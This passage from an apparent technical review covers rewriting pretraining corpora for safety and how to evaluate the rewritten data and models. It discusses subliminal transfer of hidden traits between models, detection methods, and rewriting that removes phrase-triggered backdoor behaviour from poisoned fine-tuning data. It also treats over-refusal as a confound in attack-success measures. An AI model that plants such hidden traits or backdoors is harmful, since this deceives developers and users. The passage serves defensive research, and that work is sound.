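Preferences have passed between unrelated models more readily through ordinary prose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reviews follow-up work suggesting that this prose contains faint hints of the preference, which people and language models can often find. If so, this kind of transfer is less hidden than the kind Gisler and colleagues studied.

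The transfer of hidden traits also depends on how far the student's pretraining has advanced. Tang and colleagues trained some students on a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than text. Teachers from late in pretraining passed almost no traits to students taken from step 2,000 of 143,000, but transfer had appeared by step 4,000. When students trained on number sequences instead, transfer generally increased as their pretraining advanced. Rewritten text may therefore pass on hidden traits less effectively at the very start of pretraining than later, though Tang and colleagues did not pretrain a model on rewritten text.

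### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

A developer who suspects that a rewriter has passed on a trait may not know which trait to test for. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method, STIFLE, that can find such a trait. It relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects all its output in much the same way, whereas different tasks require different skills.

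The method works as follows:

1. Have the teacher write several datasets for different tasks.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of one base model on each dataset.
3. Record how each copy's weights changed.
4. Look for a direction of change that all the copies share to about the same degree.

If Δ̄ is the average change and *S* measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction is proportional to

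*S*⁻¹Δ̄.

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes an average change of 1 with a variance of 0.01, and a skill contributes 5 with a variance of 4. The trait scores 100 and the skill 1.25, even though the trait changes the weights less.

Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks, including summarizing news stories, which is close to rewriting. The summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never one for giraffes. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks. Removing it from the model suppressed the animal preference without harming performance on the task. When they greatly strengthened it, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is, so a developer can identify the trait without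 guessing it first.

The method always returns some direction, so a person has to check whether it represents a trait. With a real rewriter, the most consistent feature might be a polite classroom tone, which could obscure a weaker preference. The experiments covered one model and only animal preferences, and the teacher had the same instruction in every task.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes another approach, which needs only one dataset. If an instruction gave the teacher its trait, that instruction should predict the teacher's output better than any other. A program searches for the instruction that best predicts the dataset and has the model put it into words. In 18 of 20 runs with number sequences, the resulting instruction named the right animal.

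Hu and colleagues sometimes recovered the trait from data that had not changed the student. Normal behavior in a student therefore does not prove that its training data are free of hidden traits. Another model, or the same one trained differently, might still acquire them.

### Rewriting that removes planted behaviour

Rewriting can also remove unwanted behaviour planted in a dataset. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, studied fine-tuning data containing examples that teach a model to behave harmfully when a certain phrase appears. In their method, open-book benign rewriting (OBBR), an outside language model rewrites each training text, using the most similar texts from a harmless collection as a guide.

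They also tested data with no special phrase, in which 2% of the examples were harmful and weakened the model's refusals in general. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) across four models.

| Treatment of the data | Harm tied to a phrase | General compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewriting with a safety prompt | 40.2% | 59.8% |
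| OBBR | 30.7% | 31.1% |

The best earlier defence against the phrases, which intervenes while the finished model generates text, left an average ASR of 49.0%. OBBR did better on three of the four models and slightly worse on the fourth. OBBR did not fully restore safety, since the average rate of general compliance was 13.1% before the harmful fine-tuning.

These results are compatible with the paraphrase experiment because the unwanted trait came from a different source. Gisler and colleagues had a model with the trait rewrite harmless sentences, and they required the meaning to stay the same. In Halloran and Bhatt's work, the harmful behaviour was in the original data, and an outside model rewrote it and was free to change the meaning.

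That freedom matters because a plain paraphrase can break up a special phrase but keeps a harmful request and its harmful answer. Plain paraphrasing therefore barely reduced general compliance, as the second column shows. The harmless examples gave the rewriter something to change the text into.

Halloran and Bhatt measured what rewriting removed, but not which of the rewriter's traits it added. Another of their tests suggests that it did add something, and that the additions can help one model but not another. They had the rewriter rework a small instruction dataset using only the safety prompt. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.5 on an instruction-following test after fine-tuning on the rewritten data, compared with 59.4 after fine-tuning on the original. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 36.1 with the rewritten data and 38.1 with the original.

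### Rewriting a small share or most of a corpus

Hidden traits are probably a minor concern if a trusted model from another family rewrites a few percent of a pretraining corpus, because transfer between different models is weak and most of the corpus comes from other writers. The developer should establish that trust by testing the rewriter itself for stereotypes and harmful behaviour, since checking its output for fidelity may not reveal them.

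The visible additions matter more, because harmful text is concentrated in certain subjects. Suppose 1,000 of a million pages discuss lynchings and a safety scorer sends 800 of them to the rewriter. Those 800 are only 0.08% of the corpus but 80% of the pages about lynchings. In the formula for skew, *r* depends on the share of the subject that is rewritten, so it is close to 0.8 for any detail the rewriter tends to invent.

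When one model rewrites most of a corpus, its habits affect nearly every subject, and few original texts remain to balance them. The model may also be more likely to pass on hidden traits. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a model on numbers generated by a copy with a preference for cats. After training on 25,800 examples, the model named cats as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, but after training on 500,000 it strongly preferred them. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new examples. All the training data came from the copy, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary text would dilute the effect.

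The risk is highest when the rewriter and the model in training share a base model, as they may when a company uses its current assistant to prepare fine-tuning data for the next version. A rewriter from another model family would reduce the risk. For a whole pretraining corpus, dividing the work among several unrelated rewriters would also make one model's mistakes and stereotypes less likely to dominate the text on a subject.

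## How to test a rewritten corpus and the model trained on it

Training a model costs far more than reading a sample of its training text, so a team should check the text for faults before training. The tests below are in the order a team would run them.

### Counting what remains in the text

Maini and colleagues propose a standard safety report card for pretraining datasets. It shows the distribution of safety scores in a sample of the data and the number of harmful phrases per million tokens in each of 14 categories, such as hate, self-harm and election fraud. Each category has a list of about 50 phrases, which the search tool Infini-gram counts quickly even in a very large corpus.

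Rephrasing lowered these counts considerably. Maini and colleagues point out that the counts should not reach zero, because a text that explains a sensitive subject has to mention it. Some of the listed phrases are poor signs of harm. The self-harm list includes "suicide hotline", so a page that tells people where to get help raises the count. Politely worded prejudice, however, may contain none of the phrases.

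The card is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of a corpus than for judging a single version. Someone should read the pages if the count for a category hardly changes after rewriting, because the rewriter may have left the harm in place, or if it falls almost to zero, because the rewriter may have dropped the subject.

### How often classifiers are wrong

The safety scores are only as good as the classifier that assigns them. Its recall is the share of harmful texts that it catches, and its precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Mendu and colleagues measured both on their 491 expert-labelled web pages and on 1,680 short texts published by OpenAI. Perspective API is a widely used toxicity scorer, Llama Guard 3 is an open safety model, and HarmFormer is a small classifier that they trained themselves.

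| Classifier | Texts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Web pages | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | Web pages | 87% | 79% |
| Gemini 2 Flash with the same prompt | Web pages | 76% | 55% |
| Perspective API | Short texts | 82% | 55% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Short texts | 56% | 81% |
| HarmFormer | Short texts | 64% | 84% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | Short texts | 72% | 91% |

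Gemini may have done worse because the researchers tuned the prompt for GPT-4o. Even GPT-4o found only 57% of the web pages with ideological harm, such as misinformation, and 61% of those with hate or violence. Most of HarmFormer's false alarms were pages that merely report an incident.

The pair of scorers in Safety Pretraining caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 1 or higher, but gave a 3 or higher to only 75% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini scored 3 or higher. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, which also makes mistakes. Smaller models also flagged ordinary pages, including a page of Christmas worksheets for young children.

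All these results date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. A team should still measure its own classifier on a few hundred pages that people have labelled, because the error rates affect how to read any before-and-after comparison. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If rewriting reduces the harmful share of a corpus from 4% to 0.5%, the flagged share falls only from 4.2% to 1.4%, and about 70% of the remaining flags are false alarms. The team can correct for this with

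true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*),

where *r* is the recall and *f* the share of harmless pages that the classifier wrongly flags. For the rewritten corpus, this gives (0.014 − 0.01) / 0.79, or about 0.5%. The correction works only if *r* and *f* are the same for rewritten text, so the labelled pages should include rewrites.

The final score should come from a second classifier that was trained on different labels and was not used to choose pages or select rewrites. HarmFormer would be a poor check on GPT-4o, for example, because it was trained on GPT-4o's labels and has the same trouble with pages that report violence. People should read the pages on which the two classifiers disagree, and a random sample of the rest to look for mistakes that both make.

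### Comparing each rewrite with its source

A safety score can't detect a missing or invented fact. For that, a team has to compare the texts claim by claim:

1. Draw pages from every subject and safety score, with extra pages by and about minorities.
2. Have a model other than the rewriter list the factual claims in each source, then mark each claim as kept, missing or changed in the rewrite.
3. List the claims in the rewrite and look for each one in the source. This step catches inventions such as the trees in the Duluth example.
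4. Ask separately whether the rewrite softens or reverses any statement. Gisler and colleagues adapted the instructions for their second judge to look for exactly this.
5. Have people check a sample of the verdicts.

The team should decide beforehand which information it wants the rewriter to remove. Otherwise the comparison will count a deleted poison recipe as a loss.

Finding no errors in a small sample gives only limited reassurance. If reviewers find no invented facts in *n* randomly chosen pages, the true rate of pages with invented facts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 300 pages, that is 1%, or a million pages in a dataset of 100 billion tokens with 1,000 tokens to a page.

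### Which models to train

Once the text passes these checks, the team can train models on different versions of the corpus, called arms. The arms should differ only in what replaces the harmful pages. The number of tokens, the rest of the corpus and all later training should be the same.

| Arm | What takes the place of the harmful pages |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing; the harmful pages stay |
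| Filtered | Extra harmless pages |
| Rewritten | Rewrites of the harmful pages |
| Style control | The same extra harmless pages, rewritten with the same prompts |
| Second rewriter | Rewrites of the harmful pages by a model from another family |

Each pair of arms answers a different question:

- Original and filtered: what does removing the harmful text do?
- Filtered and style control: what does the rewriter's style do? The same pages underlie both arms.
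- Style control and rewritten: what do the sensitive subjects, and the explanations that come with them, add to the style?
- Rewritten and second rewriter: how much depends on the choice of rewriter?

Maini and colleagues trained close equivalents of the first three arms, which had attack success rates (ASR) of 38.8%, 43.8% and 33.6%. If a style control had scored 38%, style would explain 5.8 points of the 10.2-point difference between the filtered and rewritten arms, and the sensitive content with its explanations would explain the other 4.4. If the style control had scored 43%, style would explain only 0.8 points.

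The second rewriter is the arm to drop if money is short. A cheaper substitute is to fine-tune small models on samples of each rewriter's output and compare the models, with a neutral paraphraser as a control.

A team should also test every arm for knowledge and helpfulness, and should not average the results together, because an average can hide a drop on one test. In Safety Pretraining, average accuracy on nine standard tests rose from 42.8% with raw data to 43.5% with rephrased pages, but accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, fell from 35.2% to 33.0%. That drop is small and could be chance, but lost information would also cause a drop.

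A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little without a test for excessive refusal. Maini and colleagues gave each model 300 harmless requests that look harmful, and a judge sorted the answers into helpful, unhelpful, partly refused and fully refused. The paper's introduction reports a modest drop in helpfulness, but its results section reports no drop.

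If the rewriting uses a word list, the team can also leave some words off the list and measure bias on those, as Webster and colleagues did with names starting with N to Z. The bias measure should keep its sign so that overcorrection shows up as a negative value.

### How many prompts and how many training runs

Before training, the team should calculate how many test prompts it needs. To distinguish two attack success rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the number of prompts per arm is

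*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference, called the power, at 80%. For the raw and rephrased data in Safety Pretraining, *p₁* is 0.388 and *p₂* is 0.336, so

*n* = 7.84 × 0.461 / 0.0027 ≈ 1,340.

Detecting the larger difference, between filtered and rephrased data, takes only about 350 prompts per arm. With 300 prompts, a team could reliably detect a difference of about 11 points but would often miss one of 5 points. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts.

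Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts succeed against almost any model and others against none. The term in square brackets then becomes the share of prompts on which the two models behave differently, minus (*p₁* − *p₂*)². If the models differ on 20% of prompts, about 570 prompts are enough. Sampling several answers to each prompt helps less than adding new prompts, since answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

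These calculations treat each arm as a single fixed model. In practice, training twice on the same data gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the text are random. If the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation σ, the number of runs per arm is at least

7.84 × 2σ² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

If σ is 3 points and the difference is 5.2 points, each arm needs six runs, even with unlimited prompts. Most teams can't afford to pretrain a large model six times per arm, but they can estimate σ with small models or branch several arms from one partly trained model.

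Measured bias can vary greatly between training runs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different random seeds. On the same kind of coreference measure that Webster and colleagues used, the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds. A developer who compares one treated model with one untreated model could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement.

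Sellam and colleagues then trained each of the 25 models further with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The drop was clear (*p* = 0.001) because they could compare each model with its version before CDA.

Pretraining 25 new models with CDA from the start brought the average down to 0.19. But the seeds and the test's 60 occupations were both small samples, so Sellam and colleagues repeatedly drew random sets of models and occupations, with replacement, and recalculated the difference each time. The extra improvement was not significant when they allowed for both sources of chance (*p* = 0.13). Allowing only for the seeds would have made the evidence look strong (*p* = 0.005).

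A large dataset can still contain too few relevant cases. Jourdan and colleagues trained 50 models on different samples of 10,000 biographies. At that size, the models labelled only about 41 people in the test set as surgeons. Most models recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, but some did the reverse.

### Using a probe

A probe can show whether information survives inside a model, but its results can mislead in several ways. The simplest mistake is to test the probe on words it was trained on. Tokpo and colleagues trained their probe on one set of gendered words and tested it on another. They also kept gendered words out of their test sentences for stereotyped words, because a word like "she" would reveal the answer.

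A randomisation test shows whether a probe's accuracy could be due to chance. Tokpo and colleagues divided their stereotyped words into two random groups 100 times, measured the probe's accuracy on each division, and used a *t*-test to compare the average with the accuracy on the real male and female groups. This use of the *t*-test is too lenient. With about 50 words, accuracy on random divisions would vary by roughly seven points around 50%. If accuracy on the real groups were 53%, the difference would be highly significant under the *t*-test, even though about a third of the random divisions would score at least that high. A better *p*-value is the share of random divisions that score at least as high as the real one.

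A flexible probe may also memorise its training words. To measure this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe on those labels, which it can learn only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones. The table gives results for labelling parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older language model.

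| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real labels, but the large network could have memorised most of its answers, so a simple probe is the safer choice. If none of the test words appear in training, memorising doesn't help, so this control gives no extra information.

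*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, still presents selectivity as the remedy for overly flexible probes, despite earlier criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task is unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method ranked worst on selectivity at isolating what a model knows, but best on another test.

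A control that tests a specific alternative explanation is more convincing. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would work when transplanted into another run. States from early in the model's reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in their main results beat these controls.

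When a probe separates safe from harmful examples in a rewritten corpus, the most likely alternative explanation is style. If the safe examples are lessons for schoolchildren and the harmful ones are forum posts, the probe can tell them apart without detecting harm. To check for this, the team can shuffle the labels within each style and train a control probe on the result. If every lesson is safe and every forum post is harmful, the shuffle changes nothing, so the control does as well as the real probe and exposes the problem. The team can fix this by adding harmless forum posts and harmful text written in the style of the lessons.

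### How easily a probe finds the information

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much work a probe needs to predict the labels, which accuracy doesn't show. They count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the model's representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. Sending a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives that label.

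Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each "male" or "female". The first 100 take one bit each to encode. If the probe then assigns the right label a probability of 0.8, the next 400 take 0.32 bits each. If the probability rises to 0.9 for the last 500, they take 0.15 bits each. The total is about 305 bits instead of 1,000, a compression of 3.3. A probe that learns to predict the labels sooner gives higher compression.

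This measure can distinguish real information from memorisation when accuracy can't. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173.

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, applied this to gender. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict occupations from several versions of the online biographies, then measured how far a probe could compress the gender labels. They measured bias by correlating the model's performance gap between women and men in each occupation with the share of women in it. They then froze the network, retrained only its last layer on the original biographies, and measured the bias again.

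| Fine-tuning data | Compression of gender | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by dropping biographies | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Dropping biographies, which had looked like the best treatment, let most of the bias come back when the last layer was retrained. The compression score had already shown that gender was almost as easy to extract as before, which suggested the bias could return. Repeating biographies made gender easier to extract. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) cites a similar result for treatments meant to stop models relying on misleading patterns in a dataset.

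Compression also needs a baseline. A RoBERTa with random weights scored 5.61, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original biographies. The biographies contain words like "she", and even an untrained network passes some of that information through, so a probe can recover gender information that the model never learned.

### Information that the model does not use

A successful probe does not prove that a model behaves in a biased way. The representations of the model trained on fewer biographies still contained information about gender, but its last layer used that information much less. A model may likewise represent the difference between a safe and a harmful request without acting on it.

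To test whether a model uses the information, the team has to change that information and see whether the output changes. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) did this with a small language model. Changing the gender information in the model's word vectors changed its bias on a task, which is evidence that the behaviour depended on those vectors. With a larger model, the team can remove the direction the probe found and repeat the behavioural tests. If the results stay the same, the model may not use the information, or it may hold another copy elsewhere. Unused information still matters if someone will fine-tune the model, because further training can teach the model to use it.

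### A test for each failure

The team should repeat the behavioural tests after fine-tuning on harmless data, since differences between arms may appear only then.

| Failure | Test | Result that would reveal it | Commonest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface fixes | A probe on held-out words or texts, with controls for memorising and style | Bias or toxicity scores improve, but the information is almost as easy to extract as in the original arm | The probe reads the information from the input or recognises the style |
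| Lost information | Claim-by-claim comparison, then a quiz on facts from the source pages | Claims are missing or changed, and the rewritten arm answers fewer questions than the original arm | The missing facts are ones the team meant to remove |
| Return after further training | The same behavioural tests before and after benign fine-tuning, and after retraining the last layer on original data | The rewritten arm loses most of its advantage over the original arm | The later data taught the behaviour afresh |
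| Traces of the rewriter | The style control and second-rewriter arms, with tests for stereotypes and other traits | A trait appears with one rewriter's text but not with the other's, across several runs | Chance differences between training runs |
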